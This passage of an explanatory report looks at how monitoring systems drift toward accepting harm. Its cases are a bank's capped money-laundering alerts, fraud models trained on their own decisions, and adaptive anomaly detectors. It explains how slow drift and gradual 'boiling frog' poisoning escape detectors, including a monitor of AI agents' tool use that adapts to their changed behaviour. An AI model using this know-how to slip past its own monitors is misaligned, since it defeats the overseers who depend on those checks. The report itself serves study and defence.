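Good results from earlier cuts were not their reason for cutting it either. The memos referred to concentrating on Queries, and the notes and emails referred to staff. At NASA, each safe return had seemed to confirm that the damaged O-rings were acceptable. At U.S. Bank, by contrast, the below-threshold tests repeatedly showed that the limits were causing harm, and employees asked for lower thresholds and more investigators.

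Officials also hid what they were doing. The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned them against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. When the new officers prepared a presentation for the chief executive in 2013, the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, removed its references to alert caps. He also discouraged them from lifting or disclosing the caps, saying that the OCC knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved them. The previous anti-money-laundering officer told a colleague that the programme used "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the regulator. People deliberately removed the information, so this was not what Vaughan calls "structural secrecy".

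The case for normalization is stronger in the early years. The bank had followed its vendor's advice, the committee's reason for favouring Queries had some merit, and a monthly quota may have come to seem routine. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents that listed its monthly alert targets and some of its test results, although officials did not disclose that staffing had determined the limits. FinCEN's finding that the violations were "willful" does not rule out an honest mistake by some of those involved, because in civil cases the term includes reckless disregard. But the warnings about staffing go back to 2005, so any shared belief that the caps were safe was weak from the start. By December 2009 the person in charge of the programme had described the danger in writing, and it would be misleading to call the concealment that followed sincere normalization.

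The incentives still resembled NASA's. Every extra alert immediately took up an investigator's time, while a missed report cost the bank nothing until a regulator found it. The same imbalance would affect an automated system tuned only to reduce workload, even if no one lied.

### What American rules ask for now

The bank also avoided an outside check on the software. In 2008 the OCC found that the bank had not properly validated SearchSpace, that is, tested whether it worked as intended. The bank then validated it, but in 2010 the OCC objected that the person responsible had also been running the system. After that, the SearchSpace manager wrote the validations himself and asked a colleague to sign them, explaining that a signature would not amount to a claim of having checked the software. The manager noted that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

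Current guidance for bank examiners addresses most of these failures. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the council that coordinates the federal bank regulators (FFIEC), advises managers to document their thresholds, explain why they suit the bank's risks, and test them periodically. Senior management or the compliance officer should generally approve changes, and someone independent should validate the system. Staffing should reflect the bank's risks and transaction volume, whereas U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff. The passage on thresholds sets no interval for testing and does not specify sampling transactions below the thresholds.

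On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their more general 2011 guidance on statistical models with a looser version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that nothing specific replaced it. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

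Two changes would matter to a bank like U.S. Bank. The definition of a model now excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A scoring system such as Security Blanket would probably still count as a model, but many simple Queries might not, even though the below-threshold tests found so much suspicious activity on Queries. Under the guidance, the quality of a validation also depends on its rigour rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Those who challenge a model should still be independent enough to stay objective, and a colleague signing the manager's own paperwork would not meet that standard. The guidance also recommends continued monitoring as a bank's clients and activities change, which could reveal that an alert quota had become more restrictive as the bank grew.

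The law still requires independent testing of the whole anti-money-laundering programme, and FinCEN (2026) kept it as one of four pillars in a rule it proposed in April. According to Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*, the proposal would also stop examiners and auditors from substituting their own judgment for a bank's reasonable, risk-based programme. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described both rules as proposals and reported that the Federal Reserve's would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or immaterial ones.

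Together, U.S. Bank's caps would surely qualify as systemic. But a single cut from 1,500 alerts to a slightly lower number, with a memo explaining that the time should go to Queries, might look like a risk-based choice that examiners should respect under the proposal. An examiner would need to know about the earlier cuts, the growth in accounts and the results of below-the-line testing to see the problem.

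## Fraud models that learn from their own decisions

At U.S. Bank, people decided how many alerts to investigate, and the software did not learn from the results. Many fraud systems now use a model to decide which payments to block or which claims to investigate, then train the next model on the outcomes. An early mistake can therefore limit what later models learn.

### Five steps in a circle

Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe the daily work of an anti-fraud department from their experience at the travel site Booking.com. For a card payment, the cycle looks roughly like this:

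1. **Score.** The model gives the payment a fraud score.
2. **Act.** Depending on the threshold, the system approves the payment, blocks it or sends it to an investigator.
3. **Collect labels.** A label is a record of whether a case was fraudulent. Some labels come from investigators, others from card issuers after a customer reports a fraud.
4. **Retrain.** Engineers fit a new model to the enlarged record. Online shops have enough computing power to do this every day.
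5. **Reset the threshold.** The new model's scores may run higher or lower than the old ones, so the company picks a new threshold, often one that keeps the share of blocked payments where it was.

The trouble starts at the third step because of selective labels, which means that the company learns the truth only about cases its system handled in a certain way. An insurer finds fraud only in the claims it investigates, so its model can keep missing the same kinds of fraud in the claims it pays without investigation. A card company learns about fraud in the payments it approves, because cardholders dispute them, but it never finds out whether a payment it blocked was honest. Its model can therefore learn to classify honest customers as fraudsters.

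### Claims that nobody investigates

Suppose an insurer receives theft claims and water-damage claims, and 10 percent of each are fraudulent. The insurer has investigated 100 claims of each type and happened to find 8 frauds among the theft claims and 4 among the water-damage claims. Its model therefore estimates fraud rates of 8 and 4 percent. The insurer has staff for 900 more investigations and uses them all on theft claims, where the estimated rate is higher.

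Those investigations uncover about 90 frauds. This brings the total for theft to 98 frauds in 1,000 investigations and raises the estimate to 9.8 percent, close to the truth. The estimate for water damage stays at 4 percent, because the insurer has learned nothing new about it. The gap between the estimates has widened, so the data now seem to give an even better reason to ignore water damage.

The mistake lasts because the estimate is too low. If the model had put the fraud rate for water damage claims at 15 percent, the insurer would have investigated those claims, found less fraud than expected and corrected the figure. An insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest estimates tends to correct an estimate only when it is too high.

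The blind spot in this example stays the same size, but it would grow if the insurer recorded every uninvestigated claim as honest. Adding 900 such water-damage claims to the record would lower the estimated fraud rate from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, or 4 frauds in 1,000 claims. Each further year without investigations would lower it again. The insurer would then be reasoning much as NASA did, by treating the absence of discovered harm as evidence of safety.

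A task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data, shows how misleading a record of past enforcement can be. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to work out which couriers were stealing orders. It trained its models on that record, as one version of the instructions recommended, and counted a courier as a thief only if the risk software had deactivated the account or staff had confirmed a theft. The software had deactivated 203 of the 659 couriers it had warned, and 199 of those were thieves. But 254 of the 456 couriers it had left active were thieves too. Astra's models scored 0.932 on later data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The later data had the same kind of labels, so this check could not detect the errors in them.

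### Investigating some claims at random

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that updates its model after every investigation. Each claim had two characteristics, x₁ and x₂, with values between 0 and 1, and the chance of fraud followed this formula:

probability of fraud = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x₁ + b·x₂))

The true weights, a and b, were both 1. The model started with estimates of 2 and 1 and had 1,000 investigations to correct them. The simulation ran 50 times for each way of choosing claims.

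Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk. In the simulation, this rule always selected a claim with both characteristics at 1. The formula for such a claim depends only on the sum of a and b, so the investigations could show that the weights add up to 2, but not the value of each. The estimates settled on wrong values, and more investigations of the same kind would not have corrected them. Given the starting estimates, the estimated weights should end up near 1.5 and 0.5. The model would then predict a 62 percent chance of fraud for a claim with x₁ at 0 and x₂ at 1, when the true figure is 73 percent.

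Revelas and colleagues also tried choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of investigation proportional to the fraud probability the model gave it. This repaired the learning in their simulation, and the estimates settled around the true values, but the researchers have not proved that the method always works. Fraud was also far more common in the simulation than in real insurance, since even the least suspicious claim had a 50 percent chance of being fraudulent.

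The paper doesn't report how many fewer frauds the random method finds, but its set-up allows a rough estimate. The usual method investigated claims with an 88 percent chance of fraud. The random method mostly chose claims near the middle of the range, where the chance is about 73 percent, so it would find roughly 15 fewer frauds per 100 investigations.

Random selection can lose a larger share of detections where fraud is rare. Suppose ten claims arrive in a day, the insurer can investigate one, and the model correctly gives one claim a 30 percent chance of fraud and the other nine 5 percent each. Random selection weighted by these probabilities would pick the riskiest claim only 40 percent of the time, reducing the chance of finding fraud that day from 30 percent to 15 percent.

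An insurer can limit how many frauds it misses by setting aside a small share of its investigations to test its estimates. If the insurer in the earlier example moved 90 of its 900 investigations to water damage, it would find about 9 frauds there, and its estimate of the fraud rate for those claims would rise from 4 percent to almost 7 percent in one round. It would still find as many frauds overall, because water-damage claims contain as much fraud as theft claims. If the true rate for water damage were 4 percent, the insurer would find about five fewer frauds in total but would learn that its estimate was right.

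U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests covered only cases just under the limit. Random investigation can also find fraud among cases that the model scores as low-risk.

### Blocked payments that count as fraud

When a company blocks a payment, it suspects fraud but has no proof. Tax and colleagues conclude that blocked payments should not count as labelled cases. Yet companies commonly add them to the training data as examples of fraud, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022).

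The effect can be large because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications for new accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model blocks half of the fraudulent applications (50) and 5 percent of the honest ones (495). If the bank records all 545 as fraud, about nine in ten of those labels are wrong.

The wrong labels also distort the check on the next model. The bank wants that model to block no more than 5 percent of honest applicants, but its records no longer list the 495 as honest, so blocking people like them doesn't count toward the limit. If each new model blocked everyone its predecessors would have blocked, plus 5 percent of the remaining honest applicants, the real rate would rise from 5 percent to about 10, then 14, then 19, while the measured rate stayed at 5.

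Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran this loop on more than 500,000 real online applications to a large retail bank, collected over eight months. About 1 percent of the applications were fraudulent. They trained a model on three months of data, set its threshold on the fourth month and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this for four rounds in all, moving forward a month each time and labelling as fraud any applications that earlier models had blocked. By the bank's own records, each model would have seemed to block 5 percent of honest applicants, but the real rate roughly tripled between the first round and the last. Among older applicants, it rose from 8 percent to 30 percent.

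The gap between older and younger applicants tended to widen even when each group had its own threshold. Discarding old training data seemed to bring the measured and real rates closer together, but it made the difference between the age groups worse.

This system became stricter, which is the opposite of normalization of deviance. At a real bank, so many rejections would probably bring complaints, and a manager might respond by raising the threshold. The model could then block the wrong people and also miss more fraud. The same can happen without complaints if the bank keeps the total number of blocks constant, because each honest customer the model has learned to block may take the place of a thief who would otherwise have been blocked.

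A control group can show how often a model is wrong about the payments it would block. Tax and colleagues report that online businesses commonly approve a certain percentage of transactions whatever the model's score, then wait to see which turn out to be fraudulent. In doing so, they knowingly let some fraud through. Suppose a shop's model would block 1,000 payments a month, of which 300 are fraudulent. A control group of 1 percent would let through about three frauds, but the shop would find out whether the model was right about only ten or so payments. To learn about 100 of them each month, it would have to accept about 30 frauds. It could reduce its losses by approving suspicious payments mainly when the amount is small or the model is unsure.

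A system that revises its own rules can also rely on indirect evidence. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes one tested on payment data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Once a week, a language model proposes rules for blocking some level 3 payments or releasing some level 4 payments. The system adopts the rules that pass a fixed statistical check. Nobody knows how blocked level 4 payments would have turned out, so the check evaluates a proposed release using the results of level 3 payments that went through.

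Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of records covering 16,140 payments, about 5 percent of them fraudulent. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rules raised the share of fraud caught by 7.3 percentage points, while the share of payments blocked rose only from 5.97 to 6.08 percent. The researchers also tried a version that kept unchecked free-text notes on its past mistakes, which blocked between 15 and 41 percent of payments, depending on the language model. At 41 percent, at least seven in every eight blocked payments must have been legitimate.

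### Months without an answer

Even the fraud labels that do arrive come late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days, because disputes and investigations take that long. A company that retrains its model every month and waits three months for labels will have replaced the model three times before it knows how the first version performed.

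Delays in reporting fraud can also loosen a model directly. Suppose 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, but cardholders dispute only half of the frauds within a month. If a company retrains its model on last month's payments and treats every undisputed one as honest, the model will learn a fraud rate of 0.5 percent. Its risk estimates will then be about half what they should be. If the company blocks payments above a fixed risk, such as 10 percent, it will block fewer payments even though nobody has changed the threshold.

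Waiting for the labels to mature avoids this error but leaves the company with an older model. Even mature labels omit the frauds that nobody reported, and some are wrong, as Dhama points out in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (2026).

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect decay before the labels arrive. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, trained a second model at Mastercard to predict when a fraud model would be wrong. Their system, PRODEM, uses these predictions to estimate the fraud model's current performance. It typically raises an alert if the estimated share of fraud caught, measured by value, falls below 75 percent of its baseline, or if estimated false positives rise more than 25 percent above their baseline. On two sets of real payment data, PRODEM detected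 failing models earlier and more reliably than standard statistical tests. However, the second model learns from past errors, so both models could miss a new kind of fraud.

Solozobov's monitors work without labels by checking whether the incoming cases, or the model's scores for them, still look as they did when the model was new. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a test of the monitors on about 590,000 online transactions. They detected every simulated change that altered the incoming data, but none that altered only which transactions were fraudulent.

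Solozobov repeated the exercise with 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. In one scenario he changed only the recorded outcomes, switching defaults to repayments and vice versa for up to a quarter of the loans. Every monitor gave exactly the same reading as before, because none of them uses the outcomes. Such monitors would also miss thieves who imitate ordinary customers, who make normal-looking payments more likely to be fraudulent without changing how payments look.

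The loan data also revealed the opposite problem. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors raised alarms from 2012 onwards, even without simulated damage. The overall alarm score was already at its maximum, so it could not rise when Solozobov added damage. He recommends periodically checking a sample of cases against their true outcomes, which no monitor of this kind can replace.

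### A change that the totals hide

A company that has the labels can still miss a problem if it looks only at totals. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, built a test with 500 batches of 1,000 artificial payments, about 4 percent of them fraudulent. Three in ten customers belonged to a group that was no more likely to commit fraud than anyone else. After batch 300, they simulated a faulty retraining that made the model treat membership in the group as a sign of fraud. They then reset the threshold to keep the share of declined payments unchanged, which they describe as standard practice.

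Among honest customers in the group, the decline rate rose from 11 percent to 25 percent. Among all other honest customers, it fell from 11 percent to 5 percent. The effective threshold had become stricter for 30 percent of customers and looser for the other 70 percent, but neither change was visible in the overall rate of declined payments.

Aldridge and Krawciw compared several ways of detecting the change. One was total regret, a weighted sum of all wrong decisions in which a missed fraud counted as 1 unit and a declined honest customer as 0.1. It rose by only about 3 percent and never set off its alarm in the 200 batches after the change.

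A narrower measure did. It divides the cost of the wrong decisions by the size of the prediction errors behind them, so it falls when the model is confidently wrong. If the model declines an honest customer because it estimates a 10 percent risk of fraud, just above the limit of about 9 percent, the ratio is 0.9. If it estimates a 30 percent risk, the ratio is 0.3. Once the model had begun to treat group membership as a sign of fraud, more of its mistakes were confident ones.

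| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining | Alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Share of payments declined | 12.4% | 12.4% | none |
| Loss from missed fraud, per payment | 0.0227 | 0.0238 | none |
| Total regret, per payment | 0.0334 | 0.0346 | none |
| Ratio of regret to prediction error | 0.769 | 0.745 | after 13 batches |

The 13 batches come from a single run. Over repeated runs, the average delay was 18 batches. When the researchers made the fault about a third weaker, the ratio detected the fault in only 83 percent of cases. They acknowledge that a real company would also have to wait weeks for disputed payments to come in.

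Selective labels create a bigger obstacle. To calculate the ratio, a company must know which of the customers it declined were honest, but a declined payment never leads to a dispute. The simulation included the true label for every payment, whereas a real company would need a control group to get this information.

Aldridge and Krawciw set the alarm level using early batches, from before the fault, and then kept it fixed. They advise recalibrating real fraud systems often, because criminals change their methods within days or weeks. But a company that recalibrated soon after a faulty retraining could make the fault part of its new baseline.

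### Simulations and real records

No public production record appears to show a fraud model becoming gradually looser as it retrains on its own decisions. The evidence that blind spots persist comes from simulations. The two replays of real records, by Pombal and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, show unchecked systems becoming stricter. PRODEM's data come closest to a production record, covering nine months of card payments from one large bank, with more than 3 million payments a month. But the fraud model was not retrained during that period, so any decline in its performance came from changes in the payments.

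This is weak evidence that such loosening does not happen. A company cannot detect it from ordinary records if the missing labels belong to the cases that the model has stopped selecting. Someone would have to follow a control group, or a random sample of investigations, through many rounds of retraining and publish the results. Companies have reasons not to publish. Coinbase's policy, for example, prevented Tan and colleagues from disclosing even how common fraud was in the full stream of payments. But if control groups are as common as Tax and colleagues say, some companies may already have the data to settle the question.

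## Anomaly detectors that keep relearning what is normal

Fraud models receive some labels, even if late, but many systems that monitor servers, networks and machines receive none. These systems use anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal from past readings and raise an alert when a new reading is too far from it. Because normal conditions change, many detectors keep updating their baseline from recent data. Such a detector can catch a large fault that appears suddenly and miss one of the same size that develops slowly.

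### A baseline that follows the readings

A common way to keep a baseline is an exponentially weighted average. After each reading, the detector moves the baseline a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

b(t+1) = b(t) + λ × (x(t) − b(t))

Here x(t) is the reading at step t, b(t) is the baseline, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.1, each update moves the baseline a tenth of the way toward the reading. The detector raises an alert when x(t) − b(t) exceeds a margin k.

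Suppose the reading and the baseline start out equal, and the reading then rises by r at every step. Each update removes a fraction λ of the gap, and the next rise adds r:

new gap = (1 − λ) × old gap + r

At first the rise adds more to the gap than the update removes, so the gap grows. It levels off at r/λ, where the two amounts are equal (λ × gap = r), and the baseline then climbs as fast as the reading. If r is below λk, the gap stays below k and the detector never raises an alert, however far the reading rises.

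With λ = 0.1 and k = 3, this speed limit is 0.3 per step. A reading that rises by 0.25 per step stays under it:

| Step | Reading | Baseline | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 10.01 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 25 | 22.50 | 2.50 |

After 100 steps the reading has risen by 25, more than eight times the margin, without an alert. If it rose by 0.35 per step, the gap would exceed the margin of 3 at step 19. The detector in effect measures the reading's rate of change rather than its total change.

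A sudden jump of 25 would raise an alert at once, but if the reading stayed at 25, the baseline would catch up and the alerts would stop after 21 readings. Anyone who checked the monitor later would see no alerts, even though the reading was still 25 above where it began.

Real readings also fluctuate, which makes slow changes somewhat easier to notice. If the random noise has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 2.5 is close enough to the margin that about three readings in ten would raise an alert. But a rise of 0.05 per step produces a gap of only 0.5, so fewer than one reading in a hundred would raise an alert. The reading would still reach 25, but it would take 500 steps instead of 100.

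Engineers can choose a smaller λ so that the detector discounts old readings more slowly. At 0.01, the speed limit falls from 0.3 to 0.03 per step, but false alarms also last longer after every harmless change. If the jump to 25 were only a server taking on more work, the detector would raise alerts for 211 readings instead of 21.

*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports a similar loss of sensitivity in a simulation of AI agents whose tool use gradually changed. The score from a detector that compared each agent with its own recent behaviour peaked at 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299 because the reference had adapted to the new behaviour. The same method could not detect agents passing tasks down longer and longer chains, since it measured only how often they used each tool.

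An obvious fix is to exclude flagged readings from the baseline. After a sudden jump, the baseline stays where it was and the alerts continue. In the slow example, the fix changes nothing because the detector never flagged a reading.

Yuan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive NAD*, built a network monitor that learns in this selective way. It gives each piece of traffic an error score and counts everything below a lower threshold as normal. It periodically recalculates that threshold from the scores it has accepted, discarding the oldest, and retrains its model on traffic it has classified as normal. The design is meant to avoid manual labeling, and it beat the best competing detector on three public data sets. But traffic that changes slowly enough could pass at each stage and then influence what counts as normal at the next. This process resembles NASA's "experience base" more closely than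 a plain moving average does, because whatever passed without an alarm becomes part of the standard.

### The case for relearning

A baseline that never changes can cause false alarms, as with Dynatrace's busier disk, but it can also miss faults. Mobile phone traffic varies with the time of day and the day of the week, and grows over the years. According to *Adaptive Two-Stage Online Learning for Service-Affecting Failure Detection in Mobile Core Networks* (2026), fixed limits therefore raise false alarms in predictable quiet periods and miss real anomalies at peak demand. A failure that halves busy evening traffic may still leave it at a level that is normal at dawn. Engineers can adjust the limits by hand, but a large network has too many regions and types of equipment for that to work well.

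Even a detector that has learned several normal patterns can fail when a new one appears. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes NormA, a detector that scores data against a weighted average of all the normal patterns it has learned. When the data changed to a normal pattern it had not learned, its anomaly scores rose.

Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, measured how much updating a detector helps. They used 67 hourly records of traffic to Yahoo's services and 17 records of Amazon servers with readings every five minutes. Each detector learned from the first half of a record and was tested on the second half. One version never changed, while others retrained every week on the Yahoo data or every day on the server data, using either the whole history or only the most recent data.

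The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. LSTM-AE is a neural network that reproduces the data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. SR looks for anomalies in the data's frequencies.

| Detector and data | Never updated | Retrained on full history | Retrained on recent data |
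|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM-AE, Yahoo | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| LSTM-AE, Amazon servers | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SR, Yahoo | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Retraining LSTM-AE on recent Yahoo data raised the share of its alerts that were correct from 38 to 46 percent and the share of anomalies it found from 49 to 59 percent. But SR got worse without its older data, probably because a shorter record contains less information about frequencies.

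Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also tried retraining LSTM-AE only when a separate program detected a change in the data. Retraining this way on recent data scored 0.41 on Yahoo and 0.36 on the servers, better than never updating but slightly worse than retraining on a schedule. The program may have missed some changes that mattered.

These results are good evidence against never updating a detector, but they do not test the danger in the moving-average example. The researchers removed known anomalies from LSTM-AE's training data, whereas a live system often cannot identify which readings to remove. The longest record covered only 61 days, and the scores depend on labels that other researchers have criticised.

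A second study gives weaker support than it first appears to. Mohd Rum and Song (2026), in *An EWMA-Based Adaptive Thresholding Concept for Autoencoder-Based Concept Drift Detection*, used a moving average plus a margin, as in the derivation above, to decide when a data stream had changed. On an artificial stream with no change, a fixed threshold produced 22 warnings and 25 full alarms in 157 batches, while the moving threshold produced none. But because the stream hadn't changed, a slightly higher fixed threshold would presumably have avoided the false alarms too. On real data from an electricity market, neither threshold raised an alarm.

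Mohd Rum and Song's threshold did respond immediately to a sudden change they inserted into network data. In that test, λ was 0.1 and the margin was 2.58 standard deviations. By the derivation above, ignoring noise, a steady rise of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation per batch would never have triggered it.

### Opponents who move slowly

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested the kind of attack on self-updating detectors that Zohrevand and Glässer later described. *Antidote* studied a detector that learned what traffic was normal in backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry internet traffic over long distances, and looked for anything unusual. Attackers who contaminated the traffic it learned from could substantially improve their chances of escaping detection later. A companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that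 gradual contamination needed much less false traffic than a quick attack and took only moderately longer. It called these attacks "Boiling Frog", after the tale of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating.

Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues found the same weakness in network coordinate systems (*The Frog-Boiling Attack*, 2012; first presented in 2009). These systems give each computer a virtual position, so that a program can estimate the delay between two computers that have never been in contact. Computers share their positions and can lie about them, so earlier researchers had added filters that rejected reports too far from past behaviour.

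Small, consistent false reports passed the filter, and their effects added up. In a test on a real network, Chan-Tin and colleagues measured a median error in the delay estimates of 11 percent without attackers. With 5 percent of the computers sending false reports, the error reached 57 percent after 14 hours. An older attack that used random false reports raised the error to only about 22 percent, even with more than 10 percent of the computers sending them and no filter. The researchers concluded that rejecting outliers could not secure such a system by itself.

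Researchers responded with several defences, including one that Rubinstein and colleagues built for their own type of detector. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov studied more generally how far an attacker can move a baseline. One of the update rules they analysed is the moving average described above, with λ equal to 1/n, where n is the number of readings the detector keeps in memory.

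The amount of false data an attacker needs to shift a detector's baseline depends heavily on how many past readings the detector keeps. If it keeps them all, each new reading counts for less, and the amount needed grows exponentially with the size of the shift. If it keeps only a fixed number, the amount needed grows in proportion to the shift.

Remembering all past readings also helps a detector catch accidental faults. When readings rise steadily, their average stays roughly halfway between the first and the latest, so the gap between the latest reading and the average keeps growing. In the earlier example, a detector that averaged all its readings would raise an alert by step 24. However, it would also take very long to accept a harmless change, which is why engineers shorten a detector's memory.

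Kloft and Laskov proved that an attacker who controls a limited share of the data can shift the baseline only by a limited amount, provided the false positive rate stays below a cap. They proposed monitoring that rate and switching off the learning when the rate passes a set limit. As false data drag the baseline away from genuine data, the genuine data start to raise false alarms. This check would not catch a slowly failing disk, because all of the disk's readings drift together and none are left unaffected to raise those alarms.

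Seibert, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws*, detected anomalies by checking for violations of physical laws instead of learning normal behaviour. The coordinate system they protected, Vivaldi, treats computers as if springs connected them, so their coordinates should follow Newton's laws of motion. For example, the average position of all the computers should stay at the origin. If it moves, some computer has introduced a false force, and the software can identify which one contributed most to the movement.

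Because the origin is a fixed reference, small lies add up in this average instead of disappearing into a new baseline. In simulations and on a real network, the system withstood all known attacks of this kind, and even without attackers it was 25 percent more accurate than Vivaldi. When Seibert and colleagues tailored an attack to the new rules, accuracy fell only slightly. But they could use physical laws only because Vivaldi's designers had modelled it on a physical object. No comparable law sets how much traffic a web server should receive or how often a customer should buy electronics.

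### Robots with drifting sensors

Keeping the reference fixed does not guarantee detection either. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how well simulated robots could detect gradually worsening errors in their own sensors. The four robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, are standard test bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each had a world model, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. Large prediction errors would suggest that something had changed.

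Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and supplied the baseline, which then stayed fixed. After that, Hong added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings, equal to ε times the number of steps since the drift began. Hong tried 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5.

Three families of detectors monitored the prediction errors. The first, the Doubt Index, smoothed the recent errors and compared them with their normal average. The second looked for unusual variation in the errors, and the third flagged errors that would have been among the largest in the baseline period. Hong ran 80 episodes for every combination of robot, detector setting and drift, and the main experiment with the Doubt Index alone took 46,080 episodes.

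In every family, as the drift became faster, the detector went abruptly from almost never catching it to almost always catching it. The speed at which this change occurred depended on the robot and the detector's settings. The table gives the range of these speeds for the Doubt Index and the total sensor error that drift at those speeds would produce over 700 steps.

| Robot | ε at the boundary | Total error after 700 steps |
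|---|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.007 to 0.012 | 4.9 to 8.4, if it stayed upright |
| Walker2d | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |

A better world model did not move the boundary. For HalfCheetah, the average prediction error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest, but detection hardly changed. The Doubt Index measures errors relative to their normal variation, and that variation shrank too. Hong also could not predict the boundary from the size of a robot's normal errors. Hopper had the smallest errors of the four robots and the highest boundary.

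The boundary means something different here than in the moving-average example, where a rise slower than λk is never detected because the baseline follows it. Hong's baseline was fixed while the sensor error kept growing, so a drift that went undetected for 700 steps might have set off an alarm in a longer run. Cumulative-sum tests, which add up small deviations over time, did not help in this setting because they raised alarms more than 95 percent of the time even without drift.

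Hong concludes that monitors based on prediction error cannot detect periodic drift at all. In this kind of drift, the sensor error swings up and down every 100 steps, and no detector detected it, even at the highest ε. At ε = 0.01, linear drift raised the power of HalfCheetah's error signal to about 202 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times.

That comparison is uneven because linear drift accumulates. At ε = 0.01, it reaches 7 after 700 steps, while periodic drift with the same ε never exceeds 0.01. This eventual 700-fold difference in sensor error could alone account for much of the difference in the signal.

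The size of the error probably does not explain the whole result. At ε = 0.5, the periodic error peaked at 0.5, which is more than the total linear error at the lowest boundary for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. But Hong's explanation, that the upward and downward swings cancel out, is doubtful because the monitors use squared prediction errors, which are positive in both directions and so cannot cancel.

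The figures for Walker2d raise a further doubt. Its detectors fired in 12 to 44 percent of episodes with almost no drift, so false alarms alone should have made them fire about that often under weak periodic drift. Yet Hong reports detection rates close to zero for periodic drift on all four robots. A new test that matched the two kinds of drift by size would show whether periodic drift is harder to detect.

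The result for Hopper, a one-legged robot, does not depend on that comparison. At ε = 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector had fired. The detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. Hopper is unstable and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, but the drift made it fall sooner. Hong recommends that other agents or systems monitor such machines from outside. Such a monitor would help only if it measured something that changed within those 25 steps and could act before the robot fell.

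## Medical software updates approved one at a time

Medical software gets far more scrutiny than the anomaly detectors described above, which change with little or no outside review. In the United States, many programs need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before doctors can use them, and companies usually need permission for later changes that could significantly affect safety. Quality can still decline if each new version only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

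ContaCT is a program that searches brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist when it finds a possible blockage. In the manufacturer's study, it flagged 87 percent of the scans that showed a blockage (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 89 percent of the scans that did not (its specificity). A higher alert threshold would increase specificity but lower sensitivity, as with the fraud filters.

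*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses ContaCT as an example of software that a company might want to update. Until 2019, the FDA had approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. That year it proposed letting companies make certain updates under a procedure agreed in advance, but it did not specify the procedure.

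The procedure would have to handle both good and bad updates. A company might retrain its model on more scans, which would probably improve it. It might also drop an expensive measurement or simplify the model, and lose some accuracy. Feng and colleagues add that manufacturers have sometimes changed products mainly to extend a patent, to sell a supposedly better version or to make comparison harder for competitors.

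### Nearly as good as the last one

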